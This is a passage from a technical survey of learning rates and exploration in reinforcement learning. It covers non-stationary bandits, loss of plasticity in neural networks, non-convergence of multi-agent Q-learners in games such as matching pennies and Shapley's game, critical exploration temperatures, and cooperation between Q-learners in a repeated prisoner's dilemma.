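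Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied environments that stay fixed between abrupt changes. They adapted the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which takes the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. One of their two algorithms discounts old rewards exponentially, as a constant learning rate does, and the other uses only rewards from a window of recent steps. When an action goes untried, its bonus grows as its old rewards lose weight or leave the window, so forgetting also makes the agent explore.

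An agent that forgets a share 1/M of its old data at each step loses reward in two ways. Over T steps, it needs about T/M tries to relearn what it has forgotten, and it needs about M steps to recover from each change. With S changes, the total loss is smallest when M is about √(T/S), or 500 steps for four changes in a million steps. Regret is then of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors. Garivier and Moulines proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T when changes can occur.

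They also showed that an algorithm whose regret in a fixed environment grows only logarithmically, as it can with a shrinking exploration schedule, must have regret of at least order T/log T in some environment with abrupt changes. Such an algorithm tries a poor action only about log T times in the whole run, so the gaps between tries are about T/log T steps long, and an improvement in that action can go unnoticed for that long.

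Xiaojin Zhang calculated the full trade-off between regret when nothing changes and regret when an action improves, for noise-free problems in which at most one action improves. With two actions, an improvement of 0.5 and a million steps, an agent that accepts a regret of 10 when nothing changes can have a regret of about 24,000 when an action improves. Accepting a regret of 500 in the first case reduces the possible regret in the second to about 1,000. These figures leave out constant factors.

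### What the bounds assume about the amount of change

Most of these algorithms have to know in advance how much the environment will change. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) adapts the discounting version of UCB to a variation budget V. With K actions and T steps, the algorithm's memory is K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) steps, the same as the worst batch length above. For ten actions and a million steps, the memory is about 21,500 steps if V = 1 and about 215 if V = 1,000.

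| Work | How it measures change | Order of the regret, leaving out logarithms | What the algorithm must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | Total variation V | (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | V and T |
| Garivier and Moulines | Number S of abrupt changes | √(ST) | S and T |
| Xiaojin Zhang, no noise, V at least 1 | Total variation V | √(KVT) | V and T |

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removed this requirement. Its method takes an algorithm designed for a nearly fixed environment, runs copies of it over different time spans, and restarts when the copies' results indicate a change. The method's regret grows at the best possible rate without knowing the amount of change. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that the method's test for changes does not trigger at practical run lengths,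 so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random.

Newer work has found other ways that regret increases when the agent doesn't know when or where changes happen. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) measures regret as the total shortfall below a target reward that the designer considers good enough. In a fixed environment, an agent can keep this total below a constant, however long it runs. If the environment consists of L fixed periods with unknown boundaries, the total over T steps must grow at least as fast as L × log(T/L), even with only two periods. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) studies groups of actions that change at different times. The worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of groups, even if each group changes only twice, because the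 agent has to find out which group contains the improved action.

Practitioners usually choose a memory length by experiment. *Agent57* (2020), a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games, used a sliding-window version of UCB with ε-greedy exploration to choose among its policies, whose values changed as it learned.

### Speed, simplicity and limited memory

Constant rates have advantages even if the designer expects the environment to stay the same. They correct a bad first guess much faster than a 1/n schedule when the discount factor is high (see the section on the Robbins–Monro conditions). They need no counter for each state–action pair, and the designer does not have to decide in advance how long the agent will run. Sutton and Barto note that schedules meeting the Robbins–Monro conditions often converge very slowly or need considerable tuning, and that practitioners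 rarely use them.

Tracking can even have a lower error than converging to the best fixed answer. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* with a small prediction problem and a program that learned to play Go. It can happen when the agent cannot store everything that matters. Suppose a robot alternates between two halves of a building, spending 1,000 steps in each, and an action gives a reward of 1 in one half and 0 in the other. If the robot keeps a single estimate for both halves, the best fixed estimate is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. An estimate with α = 0.1 adjusts within a few dozen steps of each move, so its mean squared error is about 0.005.

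A robot that does not record which half of the building it is in sees the building as changing, even though it never does. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues more generally that a fixed environment can appear non-stationary to an agent with limited capacity, and that such an agent's regret typically never disappears. On this view, forgetting information that will not be useful again is harmless.

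### Adapting the learning rate

The best constant depends on the noise and on the speed of change, and a designer often knows neither. One compromise, which Kushner and Huang mention, is to let the rate fall to a positive constant and then hold it there. Sutton and Barto give a rule that divides α by 1 − (1 − α)^n at the nth update. With α = 0.1, the rates are 1, 0.53, 0.37 and so on, falling toward 0.1, so the starting guess has no influence and the estimate still tracks later changes. The designer still has to choose the final rate.

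Other methods adjust the rate from the agent's own errors. If recent errors mostly have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind and the rate should rise. If the signs keep alternating, the estimate is following noise and the rate should fall. Benveniste suggested such an algorithm, which uses the same measurements for tracking and for adjusting the rate. Kushner and Yang (1995) supplied proofs for it and called the choice of learning rate a major unresolved problem in tracking. Sutton and colleagues applied a similar method, IDBD, to their small prediction problem.

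Khodadadian's paper includes a method that runs several trackers at once, with learning rates of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A run of 10,000 steps uses 15 trackers. At every step, the method compares each tracker's estimate with an extra observation of the target, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the trackers that have been most accurate so far. The method's total squared error is guaranteed to be at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that depends on the logarithm of the number of trackers. For 15 trackers and a target that stays within 1 of a known point, the penalty is about 22 over the whole run.

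The extra observation must be correct on average. This is hard to arrange in reinforcement learning because the usual evidence includes the agent's own estimates. Khodadadian obtains the observation from additional simulator runs. Choosing the rate from the ordinary updates alone is still an open problem in this setting.

### Neural networks that stop learning

When estimates are stored in a table, a constant learning rate guarantees that new evidence moves an estimate by the same fraction of the gap between them. A neural network lacks this guarantee because its learning rate multiplies a correction computed for each weight, and some corrections can shrink to zero. For example, a common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for all the data, the corrections to its incoming weights are also zero, and no constant learning rate will make the unit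 active again.

Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, showed that this kind of problem can build up over a long sequence of tasks. They trained networks to tell pairs of image categories apart, with a new pair for each task. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The researchers call this gradual decline in the ability to learn new things loss of plasticity. As training went on, more units became inactive, the weights grew larger and the internal representations became less varied.

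Continual backpropagation, a proposed remedy for loss of plasticity, resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values throughout training. Like constant exploration, it adds randomness for as long as the agent learns. In tests, methods that relied only on the usual weight updates did not maintain plasticity indefinitely.

Even a network that can still learn may track a moving target badly if its training method uses momentum, as many do. Momentum adds part of the previous correction to each new one. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) split the error into the effects of the starting point, the noise and the lag behind the target, and proved that momentum adds a penalty when the target drifts. In their experiments with drifting regression problems and a small neural network, faster drift or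 more momentum made tracking worse, while updates without momentum were comparatively robust.

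## Several learners at once: why the fixed-environment premise fails whatever the rates

When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's learning changes the environment the others face. The correct Q-values of an agent's actions depend on how the other agents currently behave, and that behavior changes as they learn. No choice of learning rate or exploration rate keeps the environment fixed while they learn, although some choices let the agents settle in some games.

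### A target that depends on the other learners

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that a hunter earns 10 for hunting stag if both do so, loses 100 for hunting it alone, and earns 5 for hunting hare whatever the other does. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth on average

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

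This is 10 if the partner always hunts stag, −45 if the partner chooses at random, and −100 if the partner always hunts hare. Each value is correct as long as the partner behaves that way.

If the other agents never changed their policies, a learning agent would face a fixed environment and Watkins and Dayan's theorem would apply, however many other agents there were, as Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023) point out in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*. Once the others learn too, the environment each agent faces keeps changing. Claus and Boutilier (1998) warned in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that the Q-values of independent learners may not converge for this reason, though ordinary Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

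With several learners, the target's movement depends on what the agent does, unlike the drift in the previous section. If one hunter switches to hare, stag loses its value for the other, who then switches too, which lowers the value of stag for the first hunter even further.

As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, the solution each agent's updates approach changes as the others learn, so the estimates need not converge even with infinite data. Each estimate averages over the others' past behavior and is not the value of any fixed game. Agents that reuse stored experience have an additional problem, because that experience comes from a combination of policies that no longer exists.

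### Why shrinking the learning rates does not restore the theorem

The problem can remain even if every agent's learning rate shrinks and all of them change more and more slowly. The game of matching pennies is an example. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first earns 1 if the choices match, the second earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns nothing.

Suppose both players are ε-greedy Q-learners with ε = 0.1, no states, no discounting and learning rates that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. If neither player's best-rated action changed after some round, each player would from then on face a fixed environment, and its estimates would converge to the correct values. If both favored heads, the second player would learn that tails is worth 0.95 and heads 0.05, and would switch to favoring tails. In each of the other three combinations, one player would also come to favor its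 other action. The best-rated actions therefore never settle. The estimates might still approach a tie at 0.5, but the players would keep switching, as in the chattering example.

Slower learning does not make these changes smaller. When the two estimates cross, an ε-greedy player goes from choosing heads 95% of the time to choosing it 5% of the time, however small the update was. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that shrinking learning rates can even make it harder to adapt to the other players, because old data keep a large weight.

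### From noisy updates to a differential equation

Mathematicians can predict the long-run behavior of many such learners by replacing the noisy updates with a differential equation. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, set out the method for games. It starts by putting the estimates and strategies of all the players into one long list θ. Each update then has the form

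new θ = old θ + αₙ × [ F(θ) + noise ]

F(θ) is the average correction when the list is θ, and the noise has mean zero. Each player's rewards depend on the others' strategies, so the correction to one player's estimates depends on the whole list.

The next step is to measure time by the sum of the learning rates so far instead of by the number of rounds. With rates of 1/n, this "learning time" is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. Each unit of learning time contains more rounds than the last, and the random errors in those rounds increasingly cancel out. The path of θ therefore gets closer and closer to a solution of

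dθ/dt = F(θ)

The Robbins–Monro conditions ensure that learning time never runs out and that the noise fades, but they do not determine where the solutions of the equation lead. For a single Q-learner, discounting makes every solution converge to the correct table. With several learners, the solutions may settle at a resting point, cycle forever or behave chaotically, with tiny differences in the starting point growing into very different paths.

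Leslie and Collins summarize what the equation implies for the noisy learners. If all solutions lead to the same set of points, the learners approach that set with probability one. If the equation has several attracting sets, the learners can end up in any that they have a chance of getting near. Under some conditions on the noise, they converge to an unstable resting point with probability zero.

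### A worked example of endless cycling

A simplified version of matching pennies shows the effect of the learning rate α. Let x be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds ½, and let y be the same for the second player. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Heads pays the first player 2y more than tails, and pays the second player 2x less than tails. Suppose both players adjust their probabilities directly, each by α times half of their own payoff difference. Each update then changes x by αy and y by −αx.

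The solutions of the corresponding differential equation are circles around the equilibrium. Each update is a short straight step that ends slightly outside the circle and multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α².

| Learning rate at update n | Sum of the rates | Sum of their squares | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | finite | finite | Stop after less than a quarter of a turn |
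| 1/n | infinite | finite | Circle forever, at about 1.9 times their starting distance |
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | Spiral outwards, reaching the edge within about 350 updates from a starting distance of 0.1 |

With rates of 1/n, the players complete just over two turns in the first million updates, and each turn takes about 535 times as many updates as the one before, so an observer might easily think they had converged. They keep circling forever because the rates have an infinite sum, the same property that lets a single learner correct a first guess of any size. These players do not explore, and exploration can change the outcome.

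### Games in which learners cycle

Lloyd Shapley published the classic example of non-convergence in 1964. In the version that Leslie and Collins use, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3, and a player scores a point if the opponent's number is one higher, counting 1 as one higher than 3. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number with equal probability, which gives each player a third of a point per round on average.

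Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the other's average past behavior. Keeping a running average is equivalent to using a learning rate of 1/n, which satisfies the Robbins–Monro conditions. If the first player chooses 1 and the second chooses 2, the first scores. The second eventually switches to 3 and scores instead, then the first switches to 2, and so on through six combinations before the cycle repeats. One of the two scores in every round, so together they earn 1 point per round, compared with ⅔ at the equilibrium.

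*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) explains when such cycles attract nearby learners. It uses a graph with a node for every combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching. If a cycle in this graph has no arrows leading out of it, it's stable under two standard models of learning, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs. Shapley's game has such a cycle. So does a game by James Jordan with three players and two actions each, in which the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first.

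Averaging over time does not help with longer cycles either. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a theorem by Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström about two-player games whose equilibrium uses every action. If fictitious play follows a cycle of more than four combinations in such a game, the players' average frequencies do not converge. The cycle in matching pennies has only four combinations, and the averages converge to the equilibrium.

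Independent learners see only their own rewards, which makes their problem harder than fictitious play, where players observe each other's actions. Leslie and Collins designed an algorithm for independent learners in which each player estimates the values of its actions quickly and adjusts its strategy more slowly, with Robbins–Monro learning rates for both. In Jordan's game and in Shapley's, the differential equation that describes their learning has an attracting cycle if the players explore little enough, so they converge to the equilibrium with probability less than 1. The cycling disappears in a second version of the algorithm, where the players adapt at very different speeds.

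Simulations with several states show similar problems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Junling Hu and Michael Wellman tested learners in a grid game in 2003. Independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, while agents that also tracked the other player's Q-values and computed an equilibrium from them converged in every trial.

A 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell suggests that better independent algorithms cannot remove the problem completely. It shows that no fixed learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if players react only to the current strategies and never use information about each other's payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that some rules that change over time or use memory do converge.

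### Where independent learners do converge

The most general positive results hold only in special kinds of games. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, studied Q-learners that choose actions by a smooth rule such as softmax. In the usual form of softmax, an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where the temperature T sets how much the agent explores. When T is near zero, the agent almost always takes its best-rated action, and when T is very high, it chooses almost uniformly at random.

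Their algorithm converges with probability one in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' interests are exactly opposed, and two-player partnership games, where both always receive the same reward. The basic version fails in some other games. For games with more than two players, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports no convergence results for this algorithm.

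Even where the algorithm converges, it generally does not reach an exact Nash equilibrium. When a player mixes several actions at equilibrium, those actions all have the same value, so the values alone do not determine how often to choose each one. Softmax gives equal probabilities to actions of equal value, which is right in matching pennies but not in most games.

In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study Q-learners in repeated games who remember a fixed number of past rounds. The learning rate for each state–action pair is a small constant divided by the number of visits to that pair. If the learners' Q-tables start close enough to those of a strict equilibrium, where any deviation makes a player worse off, then the actions they rate highest never change, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

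This works because, at a strict equilibrium, each learner's best action is better than the alternatives by some margin. Small errors therefore don't change which action each learner rates best, so each learner faces an environment that is fixed in practice. The result does not cover how likely learners are to get near such an equilibrium, or which of a repeated game's equilibria they will reach.

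*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) proves a similar result for a class of algorithms that store a policy separately from their value estimates. With Robbins–Monro learning rates, these algorithms converge with positive probability to each stable resting point of a differential equation, and never to an unstable one.

### Constant exploration moves the target

If the agents keep exploring at a constant rate, each agent's random choices become part of the others' environment. An ε-greedy hunter with ε = 0.1 who favors stag still hunts hare 5% of the time. The partner's expected reward for hunting stag is then 110 × 0.95 − 100 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 from hunting hare.

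| The hunter's action | Partner favors stag | Partner favors hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, if the partner does not explore | 10 | −100 |
| Stag, if the partner explores at ε = 0.1 | 4.5 | −94.5 |
| Hare, in both cases | 5 | 5 |

The original game has two equilibria in pure actions, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. With exploration, hare is better whatever the partner favors, so the learners in effect play a game with only the second equilibrium. Shrinking the learning rate only makes their estimates of 4.5 and 5 more precise. Stag is better than hare only if the partner errs less than 1 time in 22, which with two actions means ε below about 0.09.

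In the earlier single-agent example with a heavily penalized mistake, Q-learning could ignore the agent's own exploration, but it cannot ignore a partner's, because the partner's random choices affect the agent's rewards.

For ε-greedy learners, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) divides the possible Q-tables into regions with fixed targets, as Gopalan and Thoppe did for a single learner. Each combination of the players' best-rated actions has its own region, so the stag hunt has four. At ε = 0.1, the targets in the region where both players favor stag are 4.5 for stag and 5 for hare. Because hare's target is higher, the targets lie outside the region and the learners leave it. The targets for the region where both favor hare lie inside it, so the learners can stay there. At ε = 0.05, the target for stag when both favor it is 7.25, and both regions contain their own targets.

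Even then, a constant learning rate can end the cooperation. Suppose ε = 0.05, α = 0.1 and a hunter's estimate of stag has reached 10, its highest possible value. If the partner explores and hunts hare, the hunter loses 100 and the estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, below the estimate of 5 for hare. The hunter switches to hare, and the next time the partner hunts stag alone, the partner switches too. Each hunter explores and hunts hare about once every 40 rounds, and a single such round is enough to cause this.

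Returning to stag is much harder. The estimate would need at least eight joint hunts, with no failed attempt in between, to rise above 5 again. While both hunters favor hare, they hunt stag together by accident only about once in 1,600 rounds, and a hunter who tries stag usually does so alone. With α below about 0.045, a single slip would not make the hunter switch to hare.

Exploration can have the same effect when the exploration rate falls over time. Claus and Boutilier studied a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same reward. The reward is 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the second, and a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. Every other combination gives 0. With a penalty of −100 and a partner who chooses at random, the average reward is −30 for the first and third actions and 0.67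 for the second. Agents that begin by exploring at random therefore learn to avoid the first and third actions, and Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that they would settle on the second. Smaller penalties made the agents more likely to find one of the combinations that give 10.

### How steady exploration can produce convergence

Constant exploration can also stop learners from cycling. Most of the theory about this uses the softmax rule and a simplified model, in which there are no states, every action's estimate is updated in every round with its average reward, and the learning rate is very small. The probability xᵢ that a player chooses action i then follows

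(dxᵢ/dt) / xᵢ = (reward of i − average reward) − T × (ln xᵢ − average of ln x)

where both averages are weighted by the player's current probabilities. The first part makes better-than-average actions more frequent. The second part pulls the probabilities towards equality, and the higher the temperature, the stronger it is.

In matching pennies, this equation is easy to solve near the equilibrium. Using x and y as before,

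dx/dt = y/2 − Tx and dy/dt = −x/2 − Ty

The terms in T shrink the distance from the equilibrium by a constant percentage per unit of time; without them, the players would circle forever. At T = 0.1, the distance falls to about 28% of its previous size with each turn around the equilibrium. The players also converge to the equilibrium at any other positive temperature.

The resting points of these equations are called quantal response equilibria. At such an equilibrium, each player's probabilities are its softmax response to the average rewards that the others' probabilities produce:

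xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / [ exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T) + … ]

Here rᵢ is the average reward of action i, given the others' strategies. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995. According to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), their definition allows any continuous response rule that gives every action a positive probability and better actions a higher probability. Leslie and Collins call the same kind of equilibrium a Nash distribution.

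Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, describe the quantal response equilibria of a game as the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which every player's payoff includes a bonus for randomness proportional to T. As T goes to zero, the bonus disappears and these equilibria approach Nash equilibria of the original game.

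In the stag hunt, players using softmax with temperature T = 0.5 can settle on hunting stag more than 99.99% of the time. Above about T = 0.85, this equilibrium no longer exists, and in the only one left, both players almost always hunt hare. At T = 1, each player hunts stag with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A constant softmax temperature therefore gives every action a nonzero probability, but unlike a constant ε, it does not guarantee that the agent will try each one in practice.

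### The critical exploration rate

Papers on this model usually call T the exploration rate, although it is measured in units of reward and is not a probability like ε. The critical exploration rate is the value of T above which the learners converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point.

Hussain and colleagues proved in 2023 that convergence is certain in any game with N players if every player's temperature satisfies

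T > δ × (N − 1)

Here δ is the most that one opponent's change of action can alter the reward of any of a player's actions. In a three-player version of matching pennies from the paper, a player earns M for one kind of mismatch with a neighbor and 1 for the other, with M at least 1. In that game δ = M, so any temperature above 2M is enough. The proof shows that above the threshold the randomness bonus outweighs the players' influence on each other, so they get steadily closer to the equilibrium.

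The condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. In the two-player version of Shapley's game, δ = 1, so the theorem requires T > 1. Solving the equations near the equilibrium shows that it attracts nearby players when T is above 1/6 and repels them when T is below 1/6. In the stag hunt, one opponent can change the value of stag by 110, so the theorem requires T > 110, although the game has only one equilibrium when T > 0.85. At T = 110, both players would hunt stag about 35% of the time and lose about 18 points per round on average.

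The number of players matters less if each interacts with only a few others. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace N − 1 with each player's number of neighbors. With δ = 1, players arranged in a ring need a temperature above 2 whether there are 3 of them or 100. If all 100 interact with each other, they need a temperature above 99.

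The paper's second condition uses a number σ, which measures how far the payoffs of connected players are from cancelling out. Players in a ring converge if the temperature T is above σ. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* gives σ as 2 for a network version of Shapley's game and 0.05 for a nearly zero-sum variant of rock–paper–scissors, which can produce chaos with two players. In simulations, the rock–paper–scissors variant needed much less exploration to converge. If the payoffs of every connected pair cancel out exactly, players converge at any positive temperature.

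This does not extend to every zero-sum game with more than two players. Shapley's game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and loses a point whenever one of the other two wins one, but the original two players still cycle.

These thresholds guarantee convergence in every game that meets their conditions. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, a 2025 conference paper, instead estimated the threshold for typical games by drawing the payoffs at random. For many players and many actions, they found approximately

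T_crit = (1 + c) × √(e × (p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718 and c is the correlation between two players' payoffs. The temperature in this formula is rescaled for the size of the game, because the average payoffs of different actions differ less when there are more combinations to average over. The formula gives these values:

| Players' payoffs | Critical T, 10 players | Critical T, 100 players | Typical behavior below it |
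|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 4.4 | 16.2 | Chaos |
| Unrelated | 4.9 | 16.4 | Occasional cycles |
| Identical | 9.9 | 32.8 | Several equilibria, with the starting point deciding which |

Players with identical interests need about twice as much exploration as players in a zero-sum game. They settle easily, but they can settle at many different equilibria, and they must explore a lot before only one remains. Chan and colleagues compared the theory with simulations of games with 2, 3 or 5 players, using 40 random games per setting and 100 starting points per game. The results broadly matched, but the formula tended to overestimate the critical rate, especially when payoffs were almost unrelated.

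Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. In Shapley's game, the two players together earn ⅔ of a point per round at the equilibrium, compared with 1 point while they cycle. Hussain and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly generated games with five or seven players, where the total payoff usually fell as the temperature rose. They also proved that, in games made up of two-player interactions, players who never settle earn at least as much in total over the long run as they would at the equilibrium, provided that their average strategies converge to the equilibrium and their average regret goes to zero.

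A high temperature also moves the players further from a Nash equilibrium. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues calculated how much a player at a quantal response equilibrium could still gain by switching to its best action. For example, a player who chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time at T = 1 must value it about 2.2 points above the other, so it could gain 0.22 per round by always choosing that action. Their method for reducing these gains starts with temperatures high enough to guarantee convergence. It then repeatedly lowers the temperature of the player who could gain most, and stops when the learners no longer converge. The players still learn independently, but a central coordinator has to set their exploration rates.

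## Two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with both rates fixed

Two Q-learners that keep both rates constant never settle permanently on one pair of strategies. The share of time they spend in each pair, called the occupation time, may still settle, and Meylahn and Schäfer use it to measure how cooperative the learners are. For a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember the last round, Meylahn and Schäfer found a formula that is good at predicting the point at which mutual defection stops dominating. For players without memory, two analyses seem to contradict each other. One finds that cooperation can last forever, and the other finds that it eventually dies out.

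### Sixteen strategies and 256 pairs

In each of the four states, a player prefers one action and takes the other with probability ε/2. Each player therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which gives 16² = 256 strategy pairs.

Only three strategies can be best responses to themselves, which makes a pair of players using the same one a Nash equilibrium:

- Always defect. This is an equilibrium for all payoffs and discount factors.
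- Grim trigger. In this version, the player cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.
- Win-stay, lose-shift. The player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. It therefore repeats its move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).

Exploration reduces cooperation much more between two grim trigger players than between two win-stay, lose-shift players. With ε = 0.1, a single exploratory defection ends cooperation between grim trigger players, and it resumes only when exploration leads both to cooperate in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds. As a result, both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. After an exploratory defection between win-stay, lose-shift players, both defect once and then cooperate again, so both cooperate in about 82% of rounds.

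### What is proved and what is conjectured

The last pair of moves and the players' 16 Q-values together form a Markov chain, but the pair of strategies alone does not, because the chance that a player changes strategy depends on the gaps between its Q-values.

Meylahn and Schäfer proved that, below some critical learning rate, there is a single set of strategy pairs to which the players keep returning, wherever they start. It includes every pair in which each strategy is the best response to some strategy, so it includes all the equilibria. The proof uses the fact that constant exploration gives every finite sequence of moves a positive probability. The players may therefore, by chance, play for a long time as if following any given pair of strategies. During that time, each faces what looks like a fixed environment, and Beck and Srikant's error bound for constant learning rates implies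 that each has a positive probability of learning the best response. This can happen from any starting point, so it happens infinitely often in an endless run.

The critical learning rate in the proof is

α_c = 2D²(1 − γ)² / (D²(1 − γ)² + 4096γ²)

where D is the smallest lead that the better action has over the worse one, in any state and against any strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer scale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the Q-values by 1 − γ. For T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, a discount factor of 0.8 and ε = 0.1, D is at most 0.021, so α_c is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The learning rates in their main simulations are 0.1 or more, millions of times higher than the proof allows.

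Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time in each pair approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the starting Q-values. Returning to a set infinitely often does not imply this. They outline a possible proof with four conditions, of which three hold. The fourth is the strong Feller property, which roughly requires nearly identical starting points to give nearly identical probabilities for every possible set of outcomes.

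Meylahn and Schäfer leave open whether their process has this property, but it probably does not. Because the payoffs are deterministic, a pair of tables can lead to at most four pairs in the next round, one for each combination of moves. A slightly different pair of tables generally leads to four slightly different pairs. The probability of reaching one exact pair can therefore be 90% from one starting pair and zero from nearby pairs.

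The conjecture may still be true. The coin-flipping agent with a learning rate of ½ also lacks the strong Feller property, because each flip leads to one of two exact values, but its estimate has a unique stationary distribution. Meylahn and Schäfer note that other proof strategies may work, and that adding random noise to the rewards would probably remove the difficulty.

### When cooperation should outlast defection

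How long the players stay in an equilibrium depends on how strongly their Q-values fluctuate and on how large a fluctuation it takes to reverse a preference. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula uses only the second factor. They reason that the exploration rate, which causes the fluctuations, is the same in every equilibrium, though they acknowledge that the rewards also affect the fluctuations. For each equilibrium, they calculate the correct Q-values and find the state with the smallest gap between the two actions' Q-values, because a reversal is most likely there.

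If the partner always defects except when exploring, a player's move has no effect on the partner's next move, so only the immediate payoff matters. Defecting earns P − S more than cooperating if the partner defects, and T − R more if the partner happens to cooperate. The lead of defection is the same in all four states:

lead of defection = (1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R)

Against a partner who uses win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest lead occurs after a round in which both players made the same move. The partner will then probably cooperate, so cooperating costs the player

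(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)

in immediate payoff. In return, it makes another round of matching moves more likely. The probability of a match is 1 − ε/2 if the player cooperates and ε/2 if it defects, a difference of 1 − ε. After a match the players normally cooperate in the next round and earn R, and after a mismatch they normally defect and earn P. Allowing for the partner's exploration, a match is therefore worth

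B = (1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)

more than a mismatch. Later rounds do not change this, because the chance of a match in the round after that is the same in both cases. The lead of cooperation is γ(1 − ε)B minus the immediate cost.

Setting the two leads equal gives the critical discount factor

γ_c = [(T − R) + (P − S)] / [(1 − ε)B]

Above γ_c, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger smallest lead, and the formula predicts that cooperation dominates. For T = 1, S = 0 and P = 0.1, the critical values are:

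| Reward for mutual cooperation | ε close to 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| R = 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| R = 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.85 | above 1 |
| R = 0.6 | 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

With R = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.6, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the prediction from cooperation to defection. More exploration interrupts cooperation more often, which makes it less valuable, and weakens the link between a player's move and the partner's response. With a discount factor of 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the smallest lead is 0.248 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.105 for mutual defection.

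With R = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, cooperation's lead over defection is negative at every discount factor below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium. The same is true with the common payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 at any exploration rate. Grim trigger can be an equilibrium with those payoffs, but it rarely produces cooperation when the players keep exploring.

The learning rate does not appear in the formula, but it did affect cooperation in the experiments in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), where a Q-learner plays against itself. With a discount factor of 0.6, lowering either the learning rate or the exploration rate made cooperation more likely. Those experiments measured how many runs reached cooperation, not how much of the time players who never settle spend cooperating.

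### Testing the formula

Meylahn and Schäfer needed simulations long enough that the occupation times no longer depended on the starting point. For each setting, they ran 200 million rounds from each of ten starting points: all Q-values at the maximum, all at the minimum, the correct values for each of the three equilibria, and five sets of random values. A setting passed if the final occupation times of the main strategy pairs differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs.

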